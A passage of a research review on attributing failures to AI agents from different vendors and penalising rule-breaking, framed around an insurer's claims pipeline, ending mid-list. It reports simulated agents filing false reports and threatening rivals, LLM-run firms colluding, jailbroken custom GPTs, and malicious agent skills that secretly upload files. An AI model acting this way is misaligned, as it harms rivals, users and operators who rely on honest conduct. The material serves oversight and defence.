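Methods have improved greatly since 2025, but the ranking of the newest ones is uncertain. EMFA leads CHIEF by only two logs out of 58 on the designed system. The comparison also omits *StepFinder* (2026), which uses a language model only to encode the text of each step, then scores the steps for anomalies. It reportedly outperforms methods based on language models at a lower cost. EMFA's best results came with GPT-4o, an old model by late 2026. With three newer open models, it found the step less often, about 25–29% of the time on the designed system and 40% on the assembled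 teams.

When a method picks the wrong step, it can be far from the right one. In a test with a small model, *Who Broke the System?* (2026) found that many predictions for the designed system were more than 30 steps off. An investigator who started at the predicted step could easily be reading a different part of the task.

EMFA still identifies the wrong agent in about a quarter of failures on the designed system and a third on the assembled teams. An insurer that fined the vendor of whichever agent the method identified would often fine an innocent one, which would also weaken deterrence. It would do better to use the result to decide where an investigator should look first.

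Counting a method's results over many failures may be more reliable than relying on its result for a single failure. On the designed system, all three of the 2025 methods correctly identified which agent made the largest number of decisive mistakes, even though they were often wrong about individual logs. An operator could use such a count when deciding which vendor to replace. But this finding comes from only one system, and a method that consistently misjudged one vendor would produce a misleading count.

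Who&When also tests methods on wrong answers rather than broken rules. An agent can leak a medical file while settling the claim correctly, leaving no failed task to trace. For this reason, Shekkizhar and colleagues score the outcome and each agent's conduct separately. To apply the counterfactual to a leak, the insurer would have to define failure as the file reaching an unlisted service, then ask which earlier correction would have prevented that.

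### When part of the log is missing

The logs in Who&When contain what each agent produced but not the instructions and messages it received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, estimate that this omission makes reliable attribution impossible in at least 21% of the cases. They collected 220 failed runs with complete records and tested how removing some of the information affects attribution. The methods in this test had access to the correct answer to the task.

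| Information available | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Complete record, and the system can be run again | 67% | 33% |
| Complete record | 66% | 30% |
| No description of the task and system | 57% | 23% |
| No record of what the agents received | 56% | 19% |
| Neither | 54% | 17% |

Missing information hurts the search for the step most. Rerunning the system lets the method test whether correcting a suspected step makes the task succeed, but this adds only three percentage points. The insurer could do this with vendor B's agent only if vendor B agreed to provide a copy or repeat the run.

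Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, consider a case where more information is lost, and an auditor has the text but not the names of the agents that wrote it. In their design, each agent has a secret key that slightly shifts its choice of words. An auditor with a register of the keys can use these shifts to work out which agent wrote each passage. They tested this on Who&When logs after removing names and scrambling the boundaries between messages, and report accurate attribution. But every agent must apply its key as it writes, and knowing which agent wrote a passage does not establish which was at fault. The auditor must also average the signal over many words, so a fraud score with no accompanying text would probably be too short to attribute.

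None of these tests removes one participant's entire segment, which the insurer would lack if vendor B refused to share its log. Chen and colleagues remove the same kind of information from every agent, and the auditor in Nian and colleagues' test still has the text. Shekkizhar and colleagues' agents had private systems, but the researchers could read all their logs. The accuracy figures therefore come from investigators who had more information than the insurer would have.

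A missing log segment could also bias the result, because EMFA always names a step from the log it receives. If vendor B's log is missing, EMFA can attribute the violation to the orchestrator, the insurer's own systems or the result that vendor B returned, but not to anything that happened inside vendor B. Vendor A would then have exposed itself to blame by sharing its log. Hua and colleagues' rule that a vendor without a log loses the claim would counter this, but the vendor has to accept the rule beforehand.

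### When no single component is at fault

Even with a complete log, which component is blamed can depend on the definition used. Suppose vendor A's orchestrator enters the wrong accident date, and vendor B's agent, whose job includes checking dates, misses it. By Zhang and colleagues' definition, the orchestrator is at fault because its mistake came first. Chen and colleagues would blame vendor B's agent. They consider a run recoverable while a later component is responsible for catching the mistake, so the failure occurs when that component misses it. Both definitions are reasonable, but a different vendor would pay under each, so the insurer's terms should specify which one applies.

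Sometimes neither agent makes a mistake by its own company's standards. Suppose vendor B's agent returns a claim with the field "authorised" set to yes, meaning that the fraud check found no problem. The orchestrator treats this as confirmation that the policy covers the damage, and pays the garage $3,200. The policy doesn't cover the damage, but the gateway lets the payment through because it is below $5,000.

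Either a clearer message from vendor B or a question from the orchestrator would have prevented the payment. Choosing the earliest step would mean blaming vendor B only because its message came first. Reid and colleagues use "authorised" as an example of a word that two companies can understand differently. A common message format doesn't solve this, because both companies can use the same field and disagree about what it means.

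A shared vocabulary can help show which component broke a rule. If the insurer's agreements with both vendors define "authorised" as "passed the fraud check", the orchestrator has misread the field and vendor A is at fault. Reid and colleagues also suggest that both agents restate the terms before they commit to a transaction. If the orchestrator had to state that it was paying because vendor B had confirmed the cover, vendor B's agent would have had a chance to object. Shekkizhar and colleagues saw some agents successfully confirm terms with each other so that their records would match line by line.

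No vocabulary covers every word, so the parties also need a way to settle disputes in which each vendor insists that its own agent acted correctly. Reid and colleagues recommend terms that specify whose reading is authoritative, who arbitrates, what counts as evidence and how long a party has to cancel a transaction. In the accountability process that Cranefield and Oren describe, each vendor would use the signed logs to support its account and could raise mitigating circumstances before anyone decided who should pay.

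Such a procedure can allocate the loss and settle what the word means for future claims, but it can't find a culprit if there isn't one. Reid and colleagues call harm that arises from many individually reasonable actions "diffuse causation", and say it can be attributed only to the participating agents as a group. Penalizing them all would raise the same objections as a joint penalty on vendors A and B.

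*The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) describes a similar problem in software deployment. A human reviewer relied on automated checks, the checks used agents' reports on their own work, and the orchestrator confirmed only that the procedure was complete. An investigation would find no faulty component, because every part worked as designed. It would also find nobody who had understood the decision.

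Reid and colleagues suggest assigning responsibility to roles in advance, such as the owner of a system or the person who approves its actions, so that responsibility doesn't depend on finding a decisive mistake. The insurer could make its head of claims responsible for every payment that passes the gateway, including those that no person reviewed. It could then agree in its contracts with vendors A and B how to divide any loss that it can't trace to either of them from the logs.

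## Simulations of penalties in populations of AI agents

Once the insurer knows which agent broke a rule, it still needs to know whether a penalty will help. Economic theory addresses this question for companies that weigh their gains and losses. Researchers use simulations to study how language-model agents behave when breaking a rule can cost them money or their place in a shared system. They can run the same situation dozens of times with and without a penalty, which nobody can do with real vendors.

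### Agents that report their competitors

Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, tested enforcement that relies on the agents themselves. Agents can see some of each other's conduct and may report any agent for breaking a rule. A report can lead to the removal of the agent it names, which then earns nothing for the rest of the run. There were three environments:

| Environment | What the agents do | What they compete for | Source of the rules |
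|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing | Each advertises a product on social media | Votes from 64 simulated users | Meta's advertising policies |
| Chatbots | Two at a time answer the same request | Votes from five simulated users | OpenAI's usage policies and terms |
| Fishery | All fish in one lake, where stocks regrow | Fish | A UN code for responsible fishing |

The first two environments had between 16 and 64 agents, and the fishery had between 4 and 20. Each run lasted 15 rounds, and each setting had eight runs with different random seeds.

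Half the agents in each run were non-compliant. Ye and Steinhardt fine-tuned some of these on 20,000 examples of bad advice and insecure code, unrelated to marketing, chatbots or fishing. Earlier research had found that such narrow training can make a model misbehave on unrelated tasks. They prompted others to win at all costs. One version of this prompt added a hint that agents could use enforcement to eliminate rivals, and another included a direct instruction to file reports against them.

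In the first test, any report removed its target immediately. The fine-tuned agents broke the rules more often than the compliant ones, as expected, but they also misused reports. In the marketing and chatbot environments, a much larger share of their reports was false. As a result, the mechanism removed compliant agents almost as fast as non-compliant ones. One agent wrote in its reasoning that "it's always good to eliminate competition". A few sent private messages threatening rivals or asking other agents to report them. Nobody had trained or told the fine-tuned agents to misuse reports or threaten rivals.

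In the fishery, the same fine-tuned agents filed mostly accurate reports. Ye and Steinhardt's explanation is that an advertiser gains from the removal of any rival, while a fisher gains most from the removal of those that overfish. This is plausible but incomplete, because removing a careful fisher also leaves more fish for the others. The rate of false reports stayed about the same when Ye and Steinhardt changed the number of competitors, so the agents may not have been calculating their gains very precisely.

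The agents with aggressive prompts, by contrast, filed so many false reports in the fishery that most agents were gone within three rounds. In the other two environments, they matched the fine-tuned agents' level of false reporting only when the prompt hinted at it. Ye and Steinhardt repeated the fine-tuning experiment with a second model, GPT-OSS-120B, and again found mostly false reports in the marketing and chatbot environments and mostly accurate ones in the fishery.

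The insurer could face the same problem if it acted on complaints from its vendors. Suppose vendor A also sells a fraud check. If its orchestrator reports vendor B's agent for leaking data and the insurer suspends that agent, vendor A may win the business.

### Five ways to act on a report

Ye and Steinhardt compared the first mechanism with four others:

| Mechanism | What happens to the agent named in a report | What happens after a false report |
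|---|---|---|
| Naive | Removal at once | Nothing |
| Checked | Removal if a small model finds a clear breach | Nothing |
| Backfire | The same as Checked | Removal of the reporter |
| RepVote | A check once the reports carry enough weight, then removal if there is a clear breach | The reporter's later reports carry less weight |
| EscRepVote | The same as RepVote | The loss of weight grows with each false report |

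The checking model was Qwen3-0.6B, which is tiny by current standards. Ye and Steinhardt chose it because running a large model on every report would cost too much on a big platform. The checking model reads the named agent's actions from the last three rounds but not the agent's private reasoning, which a real platform would not have either.

RepVote gives each agent a score that estimates how likely its next report is to be valid. Every agent starts as if it had already filed two valid reports and one false one, so a newcomer's score is 2/3. After v more valid reports and f more false ones, the score is

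(2 + v)/(3 + v + f)

This is the standard Bayesian estimate for an event with two outcomes, given that starting assumption. When one agent reports another, the mechanism adds the reporter's score to the reported agent's suspicion total. Once the total reaches 2/3, the small model checks that agent. The result goes on the record of every agent whose reports contributed, and the total returns to zero. A single report is therefore enough to trigger a check if it comes from a newcomer, but not if it comes from an agent with a poor record.

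EscRepVote makes each false report cost more than the last. The first counts as 3 false reports, the second as 6, and the j-th as 3j. The total for f false reports is 3 + 6 + … + 3f = 3f(f + 1)/2, so the score becomes

(2 + v)/(3 + v + 3f(f + 1)/2)

An agent that has filed one valid report and two false ones has a score of 3/6 = 0.50 under RepVote. Under EscRepVote, the two false reports count as 3 + 6 = 9, so the score is 3/13, or about 0.23. Two reports from agents with this record would trigger a check under RepVote, while EscRepVote would require three.

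The escalation is meant to stop agents from hiding false reports among true ones. An agent can protect its score by reporting obvious breaches between its attacks on competitors. To keep its score at 2/3 or above, it needs at least 2f valid reports under RepVote and 3f(f + 1) under EscRepVote:

| False reports | Valid reports needed under RepVote | Valid reports needed under EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|
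| 1 | 2 | 6 |
| 5 | 10 | 90 |
| 10 | 20 | 330 |

An agent that files 300 reports can therefore make 100 of them false under RepVote, but only 9 under EscRepVote, without falling below a newcomer's score.

Escalation also penalizes honest agents that sometimes make mistakes. If one in ten of an agent's reports is wrong, its score after 100 reports is 0.89 under RepVote but 0.36 under EscRepVote, where it keeps falling. Ye and Steinhardt prove that the EscRepVote score approaches zero for any agent with a constant share of false reports, however small. This may hardly matter in 15 rounds, but a platform that ran for years would eventually ignore its most active honest reporters. The platform could let old mistakes expire, but dishonest reporters could then get away with more false reports.

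### Which mechanisms removed the right agents

To compare the mechanisms, Ye and Steinhardt tracked the share of rule-breakers and the share of innocent agents that each one had removed over successive rounds. They combined the two shares into a score. Removing agents at random scores 1, and a higher score means that removals fell more on rule-breakers. A separate model, GPT-5 mini, classified agents afterwards by whether they had broken a rule. It agreed with a more expensive judge on 81–89% of agents, and most of its errors were missed breaches.

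The table shows the scores for two of the four kinds of non-compliant agent, those that were fine-tuned and those whose prompt told them to file reports against rivals.

| Mechanism | Marketing, fine-tuned | Chatbots, fine-tuned | Fishery, fine-tuned | Marketing, told to abuse | Chatbots, told to abuse | Fishery, told to abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
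| Checked | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 1.34 | 1.36 | 0.92 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 3.00 | 6.83 | 2.45 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.63 | 1.62 | 1.56 |
| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.94 | 1.83 | 2.23 |

With fine-tuned agents in the marketing environment, EscRepVote scored 2.76 and the naive mechanism scored 1.33. EscRepVote ranked first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of environment and agent type. In 8 of the 12, it used the checking model less than Checked did, because many reports from unreliable agents never triggered a check.

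Backfire did best against agents that filed false reports constantly, since each rejected report removed one of them. But with fine-tuned agents in the chatbot environment, it scored 0.72, worse than removing agents at random. Compliant agents sometimes file mistaken reports, and the small checking model sometimes rejects correct ones. Backfire removes the reporter in both cases. EscRepVote never removes an agent for filing a false report.

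The scores are less certain than their two decimal places suggest. EscRepVote scored 2.76 over eight runs in the marketing environment with fine-tuned agents, but 3.40 over four runs when Ye and Steinhardt ran it again to test different penalties for false reports. That difference is larger than the gap between EscRepVote and RepVote in the same setting, so their order there could be due to chance. The advantage over the naive mechanism is much larger.

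These scores measure which agents each mechanism removed. They don't show whether the threat of removal made any agent follow the rules.

### Fines for collusion in a simulated market

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), a study of collusion, comes closer to testing whether penalties change behaviour. It simulates a market with two firms and two products, where a language model runs each firm. Every round, each firm decides how much of each product to make, and a product's price falls as its total supply rises. The firms can't communicate, but they see past quantities, prices and profits. If each firm concentrates on one product and leaves the other to its rival, both face less competition and can charge more. Earlier research found that language models often settle into this arrangement without being told to collude.

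Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues wrote the rules as a governance graph, a public file that lists the states a firm can be in and what moves it from one to another.

| State | How a firm gets there | Consequence | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Starting state | None | – |
| Warning | Signs of collusion | A public notice | The warning expires |
| Fined | Signs of collusion continue | Loss of 35%, 75% or 100% of the round's profit, with a minimum of $200 | Several rounds without signs of collusion, or use of a credit |
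| Suspended | Persistent coordination | No production for a fixed period, such as five rounds | The suspension expires |
| Credited | A fined firm uses a credit it earned through good conduct | A short period as "rehabilitated" | Return to active |

A program with fixed thresholds and no language model checks the public market data for four signs: both firms change output in the same direction at once, their outputs stay almost identical for several rounds, one firm dominates a product, or a firm makes mostly one product. A second program applies the consequences. It can make only the moves listed in the file, so a first offence can't lead straight to suspension. It records each decision, with a hash of the rules in force, in a log that it can add to but not rewrite, so anyone can check which version of the rules led to a fine.

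A firm that earned $1,600 in a round would lose $560 at the lowest rate (35%) and $1,200 at the next (75%). If it had earned $400, 35% would be $140, so the $200 minimum would apply. The fines are supposed to satisfy the same deterrence condition as penalties for vendors. In this case the gain is the extra profit from colluding, and the condition assumes no wrongful penalties (p0 = 0). Wrongful penalties are possible here too, because a firm may specialise just because one product is cheaper for it to make, so the researchers set the thresholds to keep false alarms rare.

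The experiment compared the graph with a market that had no rules and with one where each firm's prompt prohibited collusion. Each condition had 90 runs across six combinations of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Collusion was scored from 0 to 4 by how far specialisation and market concentration exceeded the level expected from competing firms.

| Measure | No rules | Prohibition in the prompt | Governance graph |
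|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion rating | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion (4) | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion (3 or 4) | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

The graph reduced collusion in all six combinations. The prohibition had mixed effects. For example, it lowered the average rating for two Grok-4 Fast firms from 3.20 to 2.40 but raised it for two GPT-5 Mini firms from 2.93 to 3.60. Similarly, a policy in the prompt did not reduce breaches in Shi and colleagues' negotiation test. The prohibition's wording may have contributed to the mixed effects, because it also told each firm to maximise its own profit.

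Publishing the penalties was rarely enough to keep the firms from being sanctioned. The programs acted in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing a total of 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. On average, the first sanction took effect around the fifth round. The system therefore worked mainly by correcting firms that already showed signs of collusion.

The comparison doesn't show how much of this correction came from the fines. Each round, firms under the graph received a notice with their status, the penalty and advice on how to recover, which was to "diversify across commodities" and avoid dividing the market. A model that followed this advice would have lowered its collusion rating even if the fine had no effect on it. A fourth condition with the same notices but no fines would have separated the two effects.

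The rating also measures specialisation and concentration, the same two things that trigger fines. Two firms could score well by making equal amounts of both products while each held back output to keep prices high. Lower profits suggest that competition increased, but the fines account for some of the drop. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms might learn to game fixed thresholds. They did not test markets with more than two firms or with firms that can talk to each other.

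### Public-goods games with punishment

Economists have long studied penalties with the public-goods game. Each player receives some tokens and decides how many to put into a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool and divides it equally among the players, whether or not they contributed. The group earns the most if everyone contributes, but each player earns more by keeping its own tokens. In experiments with people, contributions usually decline over time, but they stay higher if players can pay to punish those who give little.

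In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of the same language model play a public goods game for 15 rounds. Before each round, every agent chose between a group with sanctions and a group without them. Each agent received 20 tokens per round. Tokens contributed to a group's pool were multiplied by 1.6 and split equally among its members, so when all seven agents were in the same group, an agent got back only 1.6/7, or about 0.23, of each token it contributed. In the group with sanctions, an agent could spend one token to take three tokens from another agent or to give another agent one token.

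| Players | Average contribution (out of 20) | Choices of the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, in a 2006 experiment | 18.3 | 92.9% in the final rounds | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning (one run) | 12.6 | 70.5% | 0.88 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 |

Llama-3.3-70B contributed as much as people did but almost never punished anyone. The models trained to reason before answering generally did worse. With o1-mini, 69% of contributions were five tokens or fewer, and its explanations often described keeping the tokens as the best strategy. All of these models date from early 2025 or before, and most results come from only five runs, so the results are weak evidence of how current reasoning models would behave.

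The experiment also can't show that sanctions caused the high contributions. The agents chose their own group, so those already inclined to cooperate may have been more likely to choose the one with sanctions. The labels that identified agents to each other changed every round, so no agent could track a particular free rider.

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) compared games with and without punishment. It used open models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, in groups of four agents that played ten rounds. In four of the nine models that could be compared, contributions in the last round were lower with punishment. The largest drop was 53% of what an agent received each round. The models that spent the most on punishment tended to have the largest drops. Two models never punished anyone, and their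 contributions didn't change.

Two other experiments from 2026 found opposite effects of punishment on contributions. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found slightly lower contributions with punishment at every model size. Agents that contributed more received more punishment, which would discourage contributing. The paper treats this as a secondary result that needs replication. In *Bias Cascade* (2026), punishment raised last-round contributions in every repeated run. In one run, contributions fell from 46% of the tokens to zero without punishment, but rose from 49% to 56% with it.

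The results may differ because the models behave differently without punishment. In that *Bias Cascade* run, cooperation collapsed without punishment, so there was room for punishment to improve it. Of the eleven models with full results in Bin Tareaf's basic game, only one contributed less at the end than at the start, and seven contributed more. Punishment therefore had little room to improve cooperation in that game, though it could still disrupt it.

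Bin Tareaf concludes that a result from one model is not evidence about language-model agents in general. In another of his games, swapping the order of two options reduced one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points. For the insurer, this means a penalty that improves the conduct of vendor A's agent might not improve that of vendor B's, and might stop working when vendor A changes its model.

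In these games, players could penalise each other for any reason, whereas in the simulated market a program imposed penalties based on published evidence. The results therefore give some support to letting only a central party impose penalties, although the tasks and models differ too much for a direct comparison.

### From simulated agents to vendors' agents

The enforcers in Ye and Steinhardt's study and in the simulated market could remove an agent or reduce its income, recognise it in every round, and judge breaches from visible conduct. The insurer can do each of these only partly.

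If the insurer drops vendor B, vendor B loses $10,000 a month in fees but keeps its other customers, whereas a removed agent in the simulations loses all its income. Vendor B's standard terms also may not let the insurer deduct fines from the fees it pays. Even if they did, fines would work less well than in the simulated market, where the gain from collusion was part of the profit that the program reduced, so a 100% fine took all of that round's gain. If vendor B gains $20,000 by keeping medical files, that money does not come from the insurer's fees, so a fine of 100% of one month's fees would take only half of the gain, even if the insurer were certain to detect the breach.

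Simulated agents also can't return under another name. If they could, an agent with an EscRepVote score of 0.23 could start again at 0.67, and a suspended firm could start again as active. The simulated firms kept notes from one round to the next, so a fine could affect their later decisions, but a new copy of vendor B's agent has no such notes. The insurer could include a warning in its messages to the agent, but an agent that is well protected against hidden instructions might ignore it, so the insurer should send the warning to vendor B.

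The largest difference is in what the enforcer can see. Advertisements, chatbot answers, catches of fish and the quantities that firms produce are all visible, but the insurer's gateway log can't show whether vendor B keeps files. Suppose vendor A correctly reports that vendor B keeps files, and the insurer uses EscRepVote to check the report against the log. If the check treats the report as false because the log contains no evidence, vendor A's score falls from 0.67 to 2/6, or 0.33. A vendor that knew this would stop reporting hidden breaches, which the insurer most needs to hear about. The insurer could avoid this by adding a third verdict, "cannot tell", that leaves the reporter's score unchanged.

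The reputation scores also need many reports to be informative, and the insurer has only two vendors whose agents could file them. The scores would work better in a marketplace or a shared framework with many members, which could collect reports from many operators about the same agent and score each company's record as a reporter instead of scoring its short-lived agents.

The risk of false reports doesn't depend on these advantages, and weak evidence increases it. The insurer should therefore treat a complaint from vendor A about vendor B as a reason to investigate, not proof. If the complaint is serious, the insurer could restrict vendor B to vehicle claims during the investigation. This would limit the harm if the complaint is true and reduce what vendor A could gain from a false one.

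The insurer could copy the governance graph on a small scale for rules that the gateway can check. The first time vendor A's orchestrator tries to split a payment to get around the limit, the insurer could send vendor A a warning. After three attempts in a month, a claims manager would have to approve every payment the orchestrator proposes, and after ten, the insurer's staff would take over its payments. Thirty days without another attempt would restore the previous level of access. The insurer could do this without vendor A's consent, because each step only restricts access to the insurer's own systems.

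## Measurements of agent stores, hosted models and vendor disclosure

Public stores for agents face the insurer's problem on a larger scale. They publish rules, accept products from thousands of makers they know little about, and remove some of the products that break the rules. Researchers can count the breaches and track how the stores respond. Most of these products are small add-ons, not contracted services like vendor B's, so the insurer can't apply their rates of rule-breaking to its own vendors. But studies of these stores show how much rule-breaking gets past review and whether removed products come back.

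### Custom GPTs that break store rules

OpenAI's GPT Store offers custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that anyone can build by adding instructions, files and connections to outside services. Software and human reviewers check each one before publication. *GPTracker* (Shen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) collected 755,297 custom GPTs by searching the store for 10,000 common English words every two weeks from March to October 2024. A language model scored each GPT's name, description and suggested prompts for signs of a forbidden purpose, such as fraud or malware. Two researchers then read the 3,166 high-scoring GPTs and agreed that 2,051 of them, or 0.27% of those collected, broke the rules.

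The true number is probably higher. In a trial on 459 GPTs, the scoring caught 83% of those that broke the rules, and 74% of the GPTs it flagged had broken them. But the trial left out GPTs with low scores, some of which may also have broken the rules. A builder can also hide a GPT's purpose. Shen and colleagues found 446 GPTs that displayed web addresses listed as malicious in security databases, some of them disguised as trading platforms.

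Shen and colleagues reported 1,804 GPTs to OpenAI on 11 September 2024. By 25 September, 1,316 of them (73%) had been removed, the largest wave of removals in the data. Five builders published a similar GPT after their first was removed. One created "Vortex GPT [JAILBROKEN]" on 31 May, lost it around 31 July, and created "Vortex GPT" on 3 August. The count of five includes only builders who returned under the same account, because a builder with a new account would have looked like a new builder.

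In *Towards Safer Chatbots*, Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues (2025) tested how custom GPTs behave. They searched the store for words such as "girlfriend", "hacker" and "homework", then asked each of 782 GPTs five questions that invited it to break a policy. GPT-4o judged that 58.7% of the GPTs gave at least one answer that broke the policy. The share was 98.0% for romantic GPTs, about two thirds for academic ones and 7.4% for those for cybersecurity.

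These rates cover only three categories, which the researchers picked because specific policies apply to them, so they don't describe the whole store. The judge's verdicts closely matched a human's, but that comparison used only 40 answers, all labelled by one person. Rodriguez and colleagues left out questions disguised as fiction or role-play because human reviewers agreed with each other on them little more often than chance would predict.

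Most of the violations came from the underlying model. Rodriguez and colleagues put the same questions to plain GPT-4 and could compare the results for 382 of the GPTs that had broken a policy. GPT-4 gave a forbidden answer in 348 of these cases. The comparison is less clear for romantic GPTs, because OpenAI's rule bans GPTs "dedicated to fostering romantic companionship", which plain GPT-4 is not. This is evidence that switching vendors may not stop violations if the new vendor builds on the same model.

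OpenAI replied to Rodriguez and colleagues five days after they reported their findings and asked them to report each GPT through a public form, which was impractical for so many GPTs. Two weeks later, seven of the reported GPTs were no longer available. Shen and colleagues may have had more success because the breaches they reported were visible in the GPTs' descriptions.

The whole test cost $10.06 in model fees, or just over a cent per GPT, so cost doesn't explain why so many violations remained. The insurer could afford to test vendor B's agent this way every day, but it would have to write its own questions and check the judge's verdicts.

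### Malicious skills

A skill is a folder of written instructions for an agent, often with scripts the agent can run. Skills typically run with all of the user's permissions. *From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill that helps an agent edit presentations. Its instructions end with a compulsory "backup" step, which runs a script that uploads the finished file to a stranger's server. The instructions look routine, and many legitimate scripts upload files, so a reviewer has to read the instructions and the script together to detect the theft.

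For *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 98,380 skills in January 2026 from two community directories, skills.rest and skillsmp.com. They used pattern matching and a language model to pick out 4,287 suspicious skills. They then ran each one for up to 60 seconds in an isolated environment containing fake passwords, and watched for attempts to send the passwords out. Of the 762 skills that triggered an alert, two reviewers confirmed 157 as malicious.

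On a separate set of 300 skills with known labels, 99.6% of the method's positive verdicts were correct. The number of malicious skills it missed is harder to estimate. Liu and colleagues reviewed 413 of the suspicious skills they had not confirmed and found that 1.9% were attacks that needed several sessions. At that rate, there would be about 80 more malicious skills among all the unconfirmed ones. Another 93.2% of the reviewed skills contained triggers that had not fired within the 60 seconds, and some of those may also be malicious.

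Zhao and colleagues examined ClawHub, the main skill store for the open-source agent software OpenClaw. Their scanner translates a skill's instructions into a simple program, joins it to the skill's scripts and traces where sensitive data could go. It flagged 2,473 of the 66,157 skills that ClawHub offered on 20 April 2026. After running the flagged skills and reviewing them by hand, the researchers confirmed 627 as malicious.

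The scanner's alarms were less reliable when malicious skills were less common. On a test set in which half the skills were malicious, about 80% of its alarms were correct. On ClawHub, where malicious skills are rare, reviewers confirmed only 25% of them. At that rate, a store that removed every flagged skill would remove about three skills without a confirmed attack for each malicious one.

The four studies counted different things:

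| Study | Sample | What counted | Number found | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | 755,297 custom GPTs, 2024 | A forbidden purpose in the GPT's own description | 2,051 | 0.27% |
| Rodriguez and colleagues | 782 custom GPTs from three categories | At least one forbidden answer out of five | 459 | 58.7% |
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 skills, January 2026 | Malicious behaviour when run | 157 | 0.16% |
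| Zhao and colleagues | 66,157 ClawHub skills, April 2026 | Malice confirmed by reviewers | 627 | 0.95% |

The figures for skills don't strictly measure breaches of store rules. The two directories that Liu and colleagues studied list skills from public code repositories without vetting them, so the researchers used their own definition of a malicious skill.

### Removal and return under new names

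The directories removed all 157 skills that Liu and colleagues reported. On ClawHub, only 23 of the 627 malicious skills were still identifiable on 15 July, and all 23 were labelled "malicious" or "suspicious". Zhao and colleagues' two checks were 12 weeks apart, so they don't show how long each skill stayed up or how many people installed it in the meantime.

A few publishers account for most of the malicious skills. Two accounts published 88% of those that Zhao and colleagues confirmed, and one actor was behind 54% of Liu and colleagues' cases. A store can therefore remove most known malicious skills by closing a few accounts. The number of malicious skills is also a poor guide to how many publishers are dishonest.

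Closing an account achieves less if its owner can easily open another. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a campaign on ClawHub that the security company Koi disclosed on 1 February 2026. Within days, investigators had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. An account needed only to be a week old to publish. Friedman and Resnick would call this wait a newcomer's dues, and someone who opened spare accounts in advance could avoid it. Eleven weeks after the disclosure, Zhao and colleagues still found hundreds of malicious skills in the store.

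Some evidence suggests that publishers return. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026), a scan of ClawHub, reports that attackers republish the same malicious skill under new author names. It does not report how often this happens, and it counts each copy separately in its total of 76 malicious skills.

A store can sometimes connect such accounts without knowing who owns them. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) describes an actor whose skills had different cover stories but used the same installation method and contacted the same network address. *MalSkillBench* (2026) found that 86.3% of 703 malicious skills from ClawHub asked the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite before starting the task. A store that searched for these features could catch a returning publisher, at least until the publisher changed them.

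### Public tool servers

Directories of tool servers have had weak vetting too. *Beyond the Protocol* (2025) describes a test in which researchers built a harmful MCP server and submitted it to three popular directories, Smithery, MCP.so and Glama. The upload succeeded, and Glama labelled the server "safe to use". One test server can't establish how often directories miss harmful code, and they may have improved since mid-2025. But the result shows that operators can't rely on such a label as evidence that somebody competent has inspected the code.

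Operators also can't count on a public server staying available. *Exposed by Design* (2026) searched eleven sources for live MCP servers in July 2026 and found about 640. Of the 464 reached in the third search, 193 (41.6%) were absent from the fourth, three days later. Some may have closed, moved or failed to respond. The study then tested 414 servers for security weaknesses, which is different from testing whether they break rules, because an honest maintainer can write insecure code.

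High turnover also makes it harder to judge a server by its past conduct, since one that leaked data may reappear at another address. The insurer avoids this problem by running its own copy of the tool server, which changes only when the insurer updates it.

### Agents' conduct on Moltbook

Stores rely on staff and software to remove products, but a platform can also let its members discourage bad conduct. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, lets agents downvote each other and gives them a reputation score called karma. *Form Without Function* (2026) found that the agents hardly ever downvoted anything and that karma had little to do with the quality of what an agent posted. It found no evidence that agents enforced community norms.

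*Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) cites a study by Jiang and colleagues that classed 27% of about 44,000 posts as harmful, with higher rates in discussions of governance. The share depends on how harm is defined. *When Agents Talk* (2026) used a language model to help sort 228,684 posts by type of harm, and classification disagreements were most common for manipulative posts. According to the paper, this category may be too broad. A cybersecurity expert checked the posts flagged as malicious, the most serious category, and confirmed that they contained signs of technical threats.

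Unlike Moltbook's agents, the simulated advertisers and chatbots in Ye and Steinhardt's study reported their rivals eagerly and often falsely. This may be because the simulated agents gained business when a rival was removed, while an agent on Moltbook gains little from downvoting another. An operator that lets its vendors' agents report each other could therefore receive too many reports or hardly any, depending on what the agents stand to gain.

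### Testing which model a vendor serves

A vendor can also break a promise by switching to a cheaper model than the one the customer pays for. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) treats this as a comparison of two probability distributions. Let P_spec(y|x) be the probability that the promised model gives answer y to prompt x, and P_actual(y|x) the probability that the vendor's service gives it. An honest vendor satisfies

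P_actual(y|x) = P_spec(y|x) for every prompt x

The customer can't observe these probabilities directly but can estimate them in four steps:

1. Send a fixed set of prompts to a trusted copy of the promised model many times, and record the answers as a reference.
2. Send the same prompts to the vendor's service.
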